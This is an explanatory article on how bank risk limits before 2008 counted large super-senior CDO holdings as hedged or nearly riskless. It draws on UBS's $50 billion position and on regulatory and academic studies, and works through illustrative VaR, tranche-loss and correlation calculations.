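# Exposures that bank limits treated as hedged or riskless before 2008

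## How can a bank limit count a large position as almost nothing?

Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, several of the world's largest banks built up holdings of securities tied to American home loans, many of them subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records). UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, held $50 billion of one kind alone, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report on the losses. These banks had risk limits and staff to enforce them, but many of the limits counted the holdings as little or nothing. *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), the Senior Supervisors Group's review of eleven large firms by regulators from five countries, found that concentrated holdings of subprime securities caused most of the firms' losses up to the end of 2007.

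The notional amount of a position is its face value, regardless of how risky it is. The exposure is what the bank stands to lose on the position if things go badly. The notional amount of a $1 billion bond is written in the contract, but to estimate the exposure, someone has to judge how far the price could fall and whether another party would bear part of the loss.

### What the banks held

A mortgage-backed security is a bond whose interest and repayments come from a pool of home loans. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, repackages bonds (here mostly mortgage-backed ones) into slices called tranches, which are paid in order of rank and take losses in the reverse order. The top tranche, called super-senior, loses money only after all the lower ones have been wiped out, including some that the rating agencies had also graded AAA, their highest rating.

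A hedge is a second position that should gain when the first one loses. For bonds, the usual hedge is a credit default swap, a contract in which one party pays a regular fee and the other covers the loss if a named bond defaults. The buyer of the swap still owns the bond and bears any loss the contract excludes. The buyer also now depends on the seller's ability to pay.

Banks keep positions that they mean to resell in a trading book, which they revalue at market prices, and loans that they mean to keep in a separate banking book. UBS held its super-senior tranches in the trading book, although the Swiss Federal Banking Commission says that keeping them was a long-term investment strategy. UBS controlled trading positions mainly through value at risk and stress tests, both explained below. Using the trading book also reduced the capital, meaning the shareholders' money available to absorb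 losses, that regulators required against the tranches. A low risk figure therefore gave a desk room under its limit and made the position cheap to hold. Regulators rewrote these capital rules after the crisis.

Some assets were held in off-balance-sheet vehicles, outside both of the bank's books. Such a vehicle is a legally separate company, often set up by a bank, that borrows money to buy assets. Its assets and debts stay out of the bank's accounts, even when the bank has promised to support it.

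### From the board's appetite to a desk's limit

A limit is a ceiling on a chosen measure of risk or size that a desk may not exceed without approval. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, defines risk appetite in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) as the total level and types of risk an institution is willing to take on to meet its goals. The board of directors approves a written statement of that appetite, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer turn it into limits for business lines and for particular kinds of risk.

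That guidance came after the crisis, but the arrangement is older. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, part of a manual for bank examiners with pages dated February 1998, describes limits that run from the board down to business units and individual traders. Control staff who are independent of the traders compare positions with the limits. A trader who wants to exceed a limit must first get at least oral approval from senior managers outside the trading area, and the bank should keep a written record.

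In *Testimony of Murray Barnes Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Barnes (2010) described how limits worked at Citigroup, where he had overseen market risk in the credit trading businesses from 2005. His group set the limits, issued risk reports every day and formally reviewed the limits once a year. A desk could ask for a higher limit at any time, and the group would either approve the request, often with conditions, or refuse it and explain why.

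A limit consists of a number and a procedure for changing it, and the procedure starts only when a desk nears that number. A desk whose positions add almost nothing to the total never has to request a higher limit. The manual tells examiners that a bank's limit structure "should reflect the risk-measurement system in place". This is sensible, since a bank cannot enforce a limit on something it does not calculate. But any error in the measure then carries over into the limit, so if the measure counts a position as zero, the limit does not restrict the position's size.

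### Value at risk

Trading banks relied most on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a position should not exceed over a set period with a stated probability. A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Analysts can estimate VaR by applying past price changes to today's positions, or by calculating it from the standard deviation of those changes (the usual measure of how widely a quantity varies) and how closely different prices have moved together. They can also simulate many possible outcomes from an assumed pattern of price movements.

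An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the standard deviation. Suppose that price changes follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and average out at zero. One outcome in a hundred then lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, which gives

one-day 99% VaR = 2.33 × daily standard deviation × value of the position.

(The Federal Reserve's manual gives 2.58 standard deviations for 99%, but that figure leaves out extreme gains as well as extreme losses, and VaR concerns losses only.) Take a $1 billion position whose price has moved with a daily standard deviation of 0.01%:

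2.33 × 0.0001 × $1,000,000,000 = $233,000.

A desk with a VaR limit of $10 million could hold about $43 billion of this security if it held nothing else. If the daily standard deviation were 1% instead of 0.01%, $1 billion of the security would have a VaR of $23.3 million, and the same limit would cap the position at about $430 million. If the standard deviation rose from 0.01% to 1% after the desk had bought its $43 billion, VaR would rise to about $1 billion, a hundred times the limit, when buyers would probably be scarce. A 10% fall in price would cost the desk $4.3 billion.

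If daily changes are independent, VaR grows only with the square root of the period it covers. The one-day VaR of $233,000 therefore becomes about $1.07 million over a month of 21 trading days, still roughly 0.1% of the position.

The standard deviation could be so small for two reasons. Super-senior tranches were new and seldom traded, so they had no long price history to measure, and the Senior Supervisors Group found that some firms used the past volatility of top-rated corporate bonds instead. Some also kept valuing the tranches at or near par, their face value, while the underlying mortgages were deteriorating, and a price that is left unchanged has a standard deviation of zero.

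Newer market data would have raised the VaR figures, though perhaps not by enough to prevent a large position. Firms told the same supervisors that using newer data raised their VaR by between 10% and at least 200%, with most increases between 30% and 80%. Those percentages describe the firms' VaR in general, not super-senior tranches in particular. But if the VaR in the illustration tripled, to about $700,000 for each $1 billion, the $10 million limit would still allow a position of about $14 billion.

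VaR also ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold, and better data cannot fix this. A security that has a 1-in-200 chance of losing half its value over the period, and otherwise does not move, has a 99% VaR of zero because the loss falls inside the 1% that the calculation leaves out. A super-senior tranche is similar, since it loses nothing in most circumstances and may lose a great deal in a few.

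The weaknesses of VaR were known before the crisis. The Federal Reserve manual recorded the view that extreme price movements are considerably more common than the normal distribution implies. It also warned that measuring losses over a short period assumes the bank can sell at little loss, and it told banks to run stress tests alongside VaR. In the third quarter of 2007, each firm in the supervisors' review had between two and sixteen days on which losses exceeded VaR, while a 99% measure implies fewer than one such day a quarter. UBS eventually removed its US mortgage exposures from the daily calculation. The Risk.net article *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's first-quarter report for 2008, which said VaR was neither an adequate measure of such illiquid positions nor "an appropriate risk control tool".

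### The same bond under other limits

A bank could cap other things besides VaR. A stress-loss limit caps the loss in a chosen bad scenario, a notional limit caps face value, and a balance sheet limit caps the assets a business may carry in the bank's accounts. The table applies each limit to the $1 billion security in the illustration.

| What the limit caps | What the $1 billion security adds |
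|---|---|
| Gross notional amount | $1 billion |
| Net notional amount, if the bank records a full hedge | $0 |
| Balance sheet use, if the bank owns the security | $1 billion |
| Balance sheet use, if an off-balance-sheet vehicle owns it | $0 |
| Stress loss, if the scenario has the price falling 1% | $10 million |
| Stress loss, if the scenario has the price falling 30% | $300 million |
| One-day 99% VaR, at a daily standard deviation of 0.01% | $233,000 |

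The severity of a stress test depends on the people who choose its scenario. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, UBS had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and the actual shocks were far larger than any in its tests. Barnes conceded that some of Citigroup's stress assumptions "were not adequate". His group had built them from historical data, and people commonly believed that house prices could not fall by anything close to the 30% or more that they eventually did.

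After the losses, several firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that they had found it useful to return to notional limits, which cap a position's face value. The group called such measures "devoid of assumptions". That is true of the measurement, but someone still has to decide how high to set the limit. Banks also had a good reason for moving away from face value. According to the 1998 manual, it takes no account of how sensitive a price is. A notional limit therefore treats $1 billion of short-term government debt and $1 billion of subprime bonds alike.

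UBS had no notional limit on these positions in most of the business lines involved, and no hard limit on its balance sheet until mid-2007. Citigroup had a notional limit on its super-senior positions but still lost heavily on them. Measuring the full size of a position is therefore not enough to protect a bank, but without such a measure, UBS's managers had little chance of noticing how much the bank held.

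### Gross and net

Gross exposure is the exposure before subtracting hedges, insurance or other protection, and net exposure is what remains afterwards. This subtraction, called netting, can reflect a real reduction in risk. A bank that has bought one bond and sold short a nearly identical one (borrowed it and sold it, to gain if the price falls) runs less risk than the sum of the two positions. But the subtraction is valid only if the protection pays when the position loses and covers the whole loss.

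A net figure can hide the size of a bank's positions even when the arithmetic is right. In August 2007 UBS had positions worth 173.8 billion Swiss francs that would gain if the US mortgage market rose and 66.1 billion that would gain if it fell. The net figure was 107.7 billion, which doesn't measure how much the bank would lose if the two sides stopped moving together. Reports to UBS's senior managers left out hedged positions entirely, including those whose hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses.

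Several firms in the supervisors' review used measures that assigned zero net risk to a bond held with a credit default swap on it. This assumed that the two prices would keep their historical relationship. That relationship can break down when many holders try to unwind large positions of this kind at once, and the pair then loses money even though the bond and swap still match on paper. The 1998 manual had advised banks to limit both gross and net positions. A gross limit would have kept the size of these holdings visible regardless of how well anyone thought the hedge worked.

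### Five routes to a small number

Banks reached low figures for mortgage positions in five main ways. They counted some positions as riskless because of their rating. At UBS, the AAA grade fed into the risk measures, staff came to regard the super-senior tranches as having no effect on VaR, and the tranches dropped out of key internal risk reports. Banks also counted some positions as hedged, and net reporting removed these from the reported figures.

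Insured positions were hedged with protection from a monoline insurer, a company whose main business is guaranteeing payment on bonds. The bank's remaining risk was that the insurer would fail. UBS judged that risk largely from its own internal ratings of the insurers and did not account for how an insurer weakens as the CDOs it has guaranteed lose value.

The last two routes concern a bank's obligations more than its assets. Assets in an off-balance-sheet vehicle took up no room on the bank's balance sheet. A contingent commitment, such as a promise to buy a vehicle's short-term debt if other investors would not, cost the bank nothing to carry until somebody called on it. In its covering letter, the Senior Supervisors Group criticised firms for failing to price the risk that they would have to fund such vehicles just when money was hard to raise.

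One position could have several of these labels. UBS's hedged super-senior tranches were also AAA-rated. Citigroup's limit on super-seniors included tranches that the bank was exposed to through liquidity puts, which are contingent promises, so the same asset had both a top rating and a contingent claim. Such overlaps made the low figures hard to correct. If a risk manager at the imaginary bank had disregarded the hedge on the $1 billion security and put the whole position back into the VaR calculation, the result would have been $233,000.

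## Why were super-senior CDO tranches thought almost riskless?

Every other tranche of a CDO takes losses before the super-senior tranche, so the rating agencies' models put its chance of a loss close to zero, and few holders expected its price to move much. Bowman wrote in the trade magazine Euromoney that the exposure was "supposed to be virtually riskless" (Bowman, in *CDOs*). This view was wrong mainly because the underlying assets were much more alike than the models assumed.

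### Two rounds of tranching

When banks turned home loans into securities, they divided them into tranches, most of them rated AAA. Below these were thin tranches with ratings down to BBB, the lowest of the four main investment grades. The BBB tranches paid more interest but took losses early, and banks had trouble selling them. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, describes how banks solved this by putting BBB tranches from many mortgage pools into a new vehicle and issuing a second set of tranches against them. "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told an industry conference. Rating agencies gave most of the new tranches an AAA rating, although the assets behind them were largely lower-rated tranches.

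In *Collateral Damage* (2012), Cordell, Huang and Williams identified 727 CDOs of this general type, issued between 1999 and 2007 with a total face value of $641 billion. The average deal held 137 assets and issued seven tranches. Mezzanine CDOs, which held mainly BBB bonds, made up $299 billion of the total. The other $342 billion were high-grade CDOs, which held mainly bonds rated A or better.

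In a mezzanine CDO, the tranches ranking below the top AAA tranche averaged 36% of the deal. They included a junior AAA tranche, several lower-rated ones and usually an unrated one that took the first losses. The collateral could therefore lose more than a third of its value before the top tranche lost anything. That would be generous protection for a pool of home loans, but this collateral consisted of thin tranches of other deals, which could lose their entire value.

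### Why arrangers kept the top tranche

The safest tranche of a CDO pays the lowest interest. Across the 727 deals, AAA tranches with floating rates paid on average 0.44 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and a super-senior tranche would normally pay less than the junior AAA tranche below it. An investor who needed AAA securities had little reason to accept the lower rate, since the extra protection could not earn a rating above AAA. For example, a $1 billion tranche with a margin of 0.2 points earns $2 million a year over the benchmark, but an investor who borrows at 0.25 points above the benchmark loses money on it.

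Large banks could usually borrow more cheaply than that. They also needed little capital for these tranches. According to Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, international rules required half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. Because senior tranches appeared safe and required little capital, banks could keep whatever they had not sold.

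Arrangers also had reason to keep these tranches because their fees rose with the volume of deals. The top AAA tranches made up about $398 billion of the $641 billion, so a deal could hardly go ahead unless someone took that tranche. Some tranches went to vehicles funded by short-term debt. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS often kept theirs, while Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank passed much of the risk to others, such as the insurer AIG.

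### How a small rise in mortgage losses destroys the tranche

Suppose that a CDO holds BBB slices from many mortgage pools, and that each slice absorbs its pool's losses between 5% and 8%. All the pools behave alike. The super-senior tranche starts to lose once 40% of the slices' value has gone, so it makes up the remaining 60% of the CDO. For pool losses in the relevant range,

share of the slices lost = (pool loss − 5%) ÷ 3%

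share of the super-senior tranche lost = (share of the slices lost − 40%) ÷ 60%.

The last column of the table shows an ordinary AAA bond from the same pools. It starts to lose money when pool losses reach 23%, the average threshold Cordell and colleagues give for AAA subprime bonds.

| Loss on each mortgage pool | BBB slices lost | Super-senior CDO tranche lost | Ordinary AAA mortgage bond lost |
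|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6.2% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 7% | 67% | 44% | 0% |
| 7.5% | 83% | 72% | 0% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The super-senior holder has in effect insured a band of mortgage losses only 1.8 percentage points wide, from 6.2% to 8%. Within that band, each additional tenth of a point of losses costs the holder about 5.6% of the tranche. The 40% cushion looks thick as a share of the CDO, but it absorbs only 1.2 points of loss on the mortgages.

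These thresholds were close to the losses people already expected. Cordell and colleagues cite estimates that the consensus forecast in early 2007 was for subprime pools to lose 3% to 5%. They calculate that the average BBB subprime bond would be worthless once pool losses reached 8%. Mezzanine CDOs could therefore lose everything if mortgage losses were roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast, whereas the ordinary AAA bonds would lose nothing until losses reached five to eight times the forecast.

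In April 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB slices risked a downgrade even if house prices kept rising, should annual growth slow to 5%. Cordell and colleagues argue that anyone could have traced the collateral and estimated the losses from data available to investors. At least one bank did such an analysis before the large write-downs. On 2 August 2007, Creditflux's *Some ABS CDOs could see super senior write-downs, warns Bear Stearns report* reported that Bear Stearns had calculated losses for a sample CDO from late 2006.

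### How independent pools would have prevented this

The example assumes that every pool does badly at once. If the pools' losses were unrelated, the cushion would work very well. In a simple case from Coval and colleagues, two bonds each promise $1 and each have a 10% chance of paying nothing. Together they back a junior claim, which takes the first $1 of losses, and a senior claim, which loses only if both bonds default. The senior claim has a 1% chance of failing (10% × 10%) if the defaults are independent, but a 10% chance if the bonds always default together, which makes it no safer than either bond alone.

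With many bonds the effect is far stronger. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB slices, each with a 4% chance of losing everything and a 96% chance of losing nothing. (The rating agency Fitch put the ten-year default probability of a BBB corporate bond at 3.74%.) The chance that more than 40 slices fail is far below one in a trillion if they fail independently, but 4% if they all fail together. The expected loss on the collateral is the same in both cases, so you can't tell which case applies from the expected loss, even if you estimate it correctly.

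The agencies did not assume complete independence. Their software gave each bond a random number, correlated with the numbers of the other bonds, and counted the bond as defaulting if its number fell below a threshold. The threshold reflected the bond's default probability. In a simple version of this method, with one correlation for every pair of slices and a very large number of slices, the chance that the super-senior tranche loses anything is

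Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ) × Φ⁻¹(0.4)) ÷ √ρ].

Here p is the probability that a slice fails, ρ is the correlation between the random numbers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability of a result below a given value. The table shows the formula's results for the example.

| Correlation between slices | If each slice has a 4% chance of failing | If each slice has a 10% chance of failing |
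|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 1 (all alike) | 4% | 10% |

Fitch's ten-year default probability for an AAA corporate bond was 0.19%. With a correlation of 0.2 and a 4% failure rate, the tranche easily qualifies for an AAA rating. If the correlation is really 0.5 and the failure rate 10%, its risk is close to that of the weakest BBB bonds. Both inputs were hard to estimate because large-scale subprime lending was recent and had not yet been through a national fall in house prices.

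A low correlation had once been a reasonable assumption because the first of these CDOs held a mixture of assets. Mortgage-related securities made up only 21% of those issued in 1999 and 2000. Several of the other assets, including bonds backed by aircraft leases and loans on mobile homes, then did badly. According to *The CDO Machine*, many in the industry concluded that managers could not be experts in so many fields, and they turned to mortgages, which had a good record. By 2006 subprime bonds and tranches of other CDOs dominated the collateral, and most of the variety that had justified a low correlation was gone.

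After this change the agencies gave credit for holding bonds from different issuers. But each issuer had already spread its own loans across the country to earn better ratings, so one national pool of subprime loans closely resembled another. Combining two such pools therefore reduced the risk very little, whereas combining a pool of Californian loans with a pool of loans from the Northeast would have reduced it more.

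The same bonds also appeared in many CDOs. A CDO could take on a bond's risk without buying it by selling a credit default swap on it, and any number of CDOs could do this with the same bond. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime bonds appeared 36,901 times in the 727 deals, either directly or through swaps, so $64 billion of bonds accounted for $140 billion of CDO collateral. Between 58% and 74% of the CDO tranches rated AA, A or BBB, by value, went into other CDOs. The agencies rated each deal separately, so they had little chance to notice how much the deals overlapped.

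### What the AAA rating measured

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to pay what it owes. Depending on the agency and the type of borrower, it reflects either the probability of default or the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of the debt lost in a default. The agencies describe ratings as a ranking of long-run prospects, not exact probabilities.

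Only small differences in default risk separated the safest credit ratings. Fitch's historical default rates ran from 0.02% a year for AAA corporate bonds to 0.75% for the lowest investment grade, with eight grades in between. To tell an AAA tranche from an AA one, an analyst had to estimate the probability of a very rare event to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

The rating concerned payment, so it did not measure how far the market price might fall before a payment was missed. A bank that kept the tranche in its trading book took a loss on the day the price fell. The price of the underlying bonds could collapse quickly. One index of subprime bonds originally rated BBB, covering mortgages issued around the start of 2007, had traded as high as 98.35% of face value but stood at about 5% by August 2008.

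The rating also didn't show how suddenly a tranche could deteriorate. Merrill Lynch arranged 30 AAA-rated CDO tranches in 2007, and 27 of them were later downgraded to junk, the grades below BBB. If a tranche starts to lose money when losses on the underlying pool reach 6.2% and has lost everything at 8%, a small rise in pool losses can take it from a high rating to a low one.

Coval and colleagues emphasize most the circumstances in which a default occurs. They compare two securities with the same probability of default. One is a catastrophe bond, which fails if a hurricane or earthquake strikes. The other pays $1 if the stock market is above a certain level on a set date and otherwise nothing. Both could have the same rating, but the second fails only when most other investments are also losing money. A senior CDO tranche resembles the second security, because pooling averages out the bad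 luck of individual borrowers and leaves the losses that borrowers share. Investors should therefore have demanded a higher return than on an equally rated corporate bond. The tranche was likely to fail when a bank's other assets were losing value and its lenders were nervous, which the people setting limits could not tell from an AAA rating.

Subprime borrowers' main shared exposure was to the housing market. Robert Rodriguez, who ran the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, recalled a March 2007 conference call in which Fitch's staff said their model assumed rising house prices and would start to break down if prices stayed flat for an extended period. They said that if prices fell by 2% a year, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. This is one investor's recollection, but it fits the 2005 Lehman analysis.

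### Sensitivity to small errors

To find out how much it would matter if the agencies were slightly wrong about subprime loans, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and repaid half its value if it did. Defaults had a correlation of 0.20 within a pool and were independent across pools. A junior tranche took the first 6% of each pool's losses, a middle tranche took the next 6% and a senior tranche took the rest. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second-round CDO and divided it at the same points, giving it the same structure as a CDO of BBB mortgage slices.

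Under these assumptions, the middle tranches of the original pools earned the lowest investment-grade rating, while both the middle and senior tranches of the second-round CDO earned AAA.

When the researchers doubled the bonds' default probability to 10%, the senior tranche of an original pool lost only 0.01% of its expected payment, although its rating slipped into the A range. In the second-round CDO, the middle tranche lost half its expected payment and fell from AAA to below the bottom of the rating scale. The second-round senior tranche, the closest counterpart to a super-senior, was still AAA at 10%, so a test that only doubled the default probability would have shown no problem. At 12.5%, its rating was in the single-B range, well into junk.

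Coval and colleagues chose illustrative values that were broadly typical of the market and did not fit them to actual mortgage deals. They also assumed that separate pools are independent, which favours the second-round CDO. The CDO still fails in the simulation because an error in the default probability applies to all 40 pools at once, so adding more pools gives no protection against it. They suggest treating the default probability and the correlation as uncertain when assigning a rating, and they accept that far fewer tranches would then qualify as AAA.

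### What the tranches lost

Cordell and colleagues calculated each tranche's write-down by subtracting the principal it had repaid from its original face value. By March 2011, 213 of the 727 CDOs had paid down or been liquidated. For the other 514, they estimated the sale value of the remaining $222 billion of collateral and applied each deal's payment rules to determine which tranches would receive the money. Write-downs totaled $420 billion, or 65% of everything issued.

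About 71% of those write-downs had already occurred. The rest is an estimate based on 2011 market prices and models, and it may be too high because buyers of distressed bonds pay less than they expect to get back. But even if the remaining collateral had repaid in full, write-downs would still have been about $296 billion, or 46% of issuance.

The study's senior AAA class, the nearest match to super-senior, lost 55% on average, and junior AAA tranches lost 80%. These averages weight all tranches equally. Tranches issued in later years lost much more.

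| Year of issue | Average write-down, senior AAA | Average write-down, junior AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 13% | 20% |
| 2003 | 16% | 44% |
| 2004 | 26% | 71% |
| 2005 | 44% | 83% |
| 2006 | 67% | 94% |
| 2007 | 76% | 93% |

Losses on senior tranches varied more than the all-or-nothing example would suggest. A quarter of the tranches lost 22% or less, and a quarter lost 90% or more. Real CDOs held a mixture of bonds from different years, and some had better collateral than BBB slices. The sample also included 123 unrated securities that ranked above the AAA tranches. After adjusting for their other features, these lost about five percentage points more than AAA securities, though the statistical evidence for that difference is weak.

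The data also offer some evidence on whether arrangers knew that they were making bad securities. If they did, banks that were betting against the mortgage market should have arranged the worst-performing deals. Cordell and colleagues compared the 17 largest arrangers, adjusting for the characteristics of their deals, and found the worst results at UBS, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. Their CDOs lost seven to eight percentage points more than those of small arrangers, although Morgan Stanley's difference is not statistically significant. All four banks took large write-downs on CDOs, often because they had kept the top tranches. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against subprime mortgages, had results close to those of small arrangers.

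This suggests that the banks with the largest holdings mostly believed the tranches were almost riskless. They may still have been careless, since the managers involved earned bonuses while the deals were profitable, and an AAA rating gave them little reason to look further.

Later research has confirmed that these securities performed extremely poorly. *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, cites five studies that document this, including a 2019 follow-up by Cordell, Feldberg and Sass, *The role of ABS CDOs in the financial crisis*.

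### Ordinary AAA mortgage bonds did much better

In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) judge that the rating agencies' errors on AAA mortgage securities were modest. They studied American mortgage securities without government backing, of which lenders issued about $5.8 trillion between 1987 and 2013, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. Those rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, and the AAA securities backed by subprime loans did particularly well.

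A loss of 2.3% is still many times what Fitch's record for AAA companies would imply. But that record averages good and bad periods, while these bonds went through one of the worst housing markets in American history. The result also agrees with the loss example, in which a pool loss of 8% leaves the ordinary AAA bond untouched but wipes out the super-senior CDO tranche. The agencies' worst error with AAA ratings was therefore in the second round of tranching, where they treated many similar BBB slices as diverse.

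Even a bank that held only the ordinary bonds could have been in difficulty in 2008, because a trading book records a fall in price even if it later reverses. The 2.3% measures only money that borrowers never repaid. Most of the losses on super-senior tranches, by contrast, were permanent.

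## How did UBS accumulate $50 billion of super-senior CDOs within its limits?

UBS held almost no super-senior CDO tranches at the start of 2006 and about $50 billion by the summer of 2007. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission investigated the bank's losses and did not trace them to any breach of a limit. The tranches used so little of UBS's limits that the bank could keep adding more.

On 18 April 2008 UBS published a report to shareholders on its subprime losses up to the end of 2007. It summarized a longer report that the bank's legal and internal audit departments had written for the Commission, with help from two law firms and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. In September the Commission said its own investigation confirmed UBS's conclusions "in all relevant aspects". The Commission built on the bank's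 inquiry, so the two reports are not fully independent. But UBS's account was damaging to the bank, which had little reason to exaggerate its own failures.

### A growth plan with little room for risk

In mid-2005 UBS launched Dillon Read Capital Management (DRCM), an in-house hedge fund business under the former head of its investment bank. The fixed income business, which trades bonds and related products, had to rebuild the skills it had lost to DRCM. The board also wanted the investment bank to overtake its rivals. UBS committed billions of dollars in late 2005 and early 2006 to try to dominate the CDO markets, according to CNN Money's *How UBS came undone* (2008). The Sunday Telegraph (2008), citing the shareholder report, reports that the CDO desk grew from nothing to $50 billion between February 2006 and September 2007. That is an average of about $2.6 billion a month.

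The same board was cautious about risk. UBS repeatedly refused the investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and turned down leveraged finance deals (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt). After losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, it strictly preferred securities it could trade to loans it might be unable to sell.

Some people the Commission interviewed thought the growth targets conflicted with the low appetite for risk, while others thought the existing limits left enough room for an attractive portfolio. Either way, a manager who had to raise profits and could not count on a higher limit had good reason to look for assets that used little of the existing one. Super-senior tranches were suitable because they were AAA-rated securities, and the bank had learned from its history to regard securities as safer than loans. UBS's caution may therefore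 have led it to buy the tranches.

### Tranches UBS kept and tranches it bought

UBS bought $20.8 billion of the $50 billion from third parties, according to the shareholder report that the financial blogger Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. The other $29.2 billion was therefore in tranches of CDOs that UBS had arranged itself.

UBS kept the tranches of its own deals partly to earn the arranging fees. The desk earned about 1.25% to 1.5% of face value on a mezzanine CDO and 0.3% to 0.5% on a high-grade one, according to the shareholder report quoted in *Lessons from the Financial Crisis for Risk Management* (Kashyap 2010), a paper for the US crisis inquiry. A $1 billion mezzanine deal thus brought in $12.5 million to $15 million at once. Suppose UBS kept the top 64%, the average size of that tranche in mezzanine deals, and earned 0.2 percentage points (an invented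 figure) more on it than it paid for the money. The retained tranche would add only about $1.3 million a year, so its main use was to complete the deal.

That reasoning does not apply to the $20.8 billion of tranches that UBS bought, because it earned no arranging fee on them. Salmon had guessed that banks were left with these tranches because nobody else would take them, but he dropped that explanation a day later, when he read that UBS had also bought other banks' tranches. UBS must have wanted the tranches it bought for their interest, even though it was low.

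### Funding that made a thin margin pay

The Commission describes both the retained and the purchased tranches as a carry trade, in which an investor borrows at a low rate to hold an asset that pays a higher one. UBS could borrow cheaply because its credit rating was AA+, one step below the top. Until the summer of 2007, it passed this advantage on to all its businesses on the same terms, which were generous by its competitors' standards. A desk paid no more to fund a risky asset than a safe one, and it could use the bank's short-term borrowing to fund assets that would be slow to sell. Kashyap adds that AAA mortgage securities apparently carried a very low internal charge and that traders could count everything they earned above it as income.

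At the invented margin of 0.2 points, $1 billion of tranches earns $2 million a year and $50 billion earns $100 million. The Commission makes the same general point, that with such a low yield the trade was attractive only if the position was very large. If UBS had charged the desk an extra quarter of a percentage point for holding assets that might be hard to sell, the $100 million profit would have become a $25 million loss. The desk would then have had no reason to hold the tranches for their interest, so a modest charge could have restrained the position even without a limit on it.

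UBS had discussed its internal funding terms repeatedly since 2004 but left them almost unchanged. It wanted to support the investment bank's growth, and managers generally believed the risk controls were sensitive enough to catch any excess. UBS could therefore justify cheap funding by pointing to its risk limits, although those limits barely counted the super-senior tranches.

### How the tranches became "VaR neutral"

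According to the Commission, both the traders and the control staff gave too much weight to the tranches' AAA rating, and the risk measures reflected this.

A change to the VaR model in 2004 had already lowered the bank's measured risk. The Sunday Telegraph quotes UBS's announcement that the new model used more historical data on particular products, including mortgage-backed securities. UBS said the resulting fall in VaR partly reflected its growing holdings of highly rated assets. The change was defensible, since a model should normally use data on the products a bank holds. But American house prices had been rising for years, so the price history of mortgage securities showed little sign of trouble, and using more of it could lower VaR even as the bank's holdings grew.

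UBS staff viewed the super-senior tranches as "VaR neutral", and key internal risk reports left such positions out, so managers could not tell from those reports whether the bank held $10 billion of the tranches or $50 billion.

Making a CDO even seemed to reduce UBS's risk. Before a deal closed, the desk collected bonds in a "warehouse" and left them unhedged. Once the deal closed, the desk sold the lower tranches, kept the super-senior tranche and arranged a hedge on it. For example, if UBS sold $360 million of a $1 billion deal as lower tranches, it kept $640 million. On paper, $1 billion of unhedged bonds had become a hedged AAA position with no effect on VaR. The managers of the fixed income business believed that this improved the bank's position, and in one respect it did, since other investors now bore the first losses. But the bank still held almost two-thirds of the deal, and it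 had room under its limits to fill the warehouse again.

According to the Commission's report, the fixed income business wrote a "White Paper" at the end of May 2007 that forecast considerable growth in securitization and said this would require substantially higher VaR limits. Its managers also considered asking for higher risk limits so they could keep more super-senior tranches. If the tranches were VaR neutral, they should not have needed more room. But the warehouse and newly retained tranches still waiting for a hedge could use some of the VaR limit, which probably explains why the business wanted higher limits. VaR limits restrained this unhedged stock to some extent, but they had very little effect on the hedged tranches, which kept accumulating.

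### The AMPS hedge

UBS's super-senior tranches fell into three groups. UBS had insured some through negative-basis trades, often with protection from monoline insurers. Some had no hedge yet. The largest group had a hedge that UBS called AMPS (Amplified Mortgage Portfolio), which covered only the first losses, usually up to 2% to 4% of the face value but sometimes more. According to the shareholder report, the desk then "considered the position as fully hedged".

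The table shows the loss left to the bank on $1 billion of tranches with such a hedge, ignoring the cost of the protection.

| Fall in the tranches' value | Loss left with 2% cover | Loss left with 4% cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | $0 |
| 4% | $20 million | $0 |
| 10% | $80 million | $60 million |
| 30% | $280 million | $260 million |
| 50% | $480 million | $460 million |

With 2% cover on $1 billion of tranches, the protection pays at most $20 million. If the tranches fall by 30%, they lose $300 million, and the bank bears $280 million on a position it leaves out of its reports as hedged. Cover of 4% would save the bank only another $20 million. Even 4% cover on all $50 billion would have paid $2 billion, less than a tenth of what UBS eventually wrote down on the tranches.

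The shareholder report describes protection on "a proportion of the nominal position". Salmon said he was unsure what this meant after reading the passage several times. It could mean an ordinary hedge on $20 million of each $1 billion, which would have paid only $6 million (30% of $20 million) after a 30% fall. The Commission describes AMPS as "first-loss protection of 2-4%", which is the more generous reading and the one used in the table.

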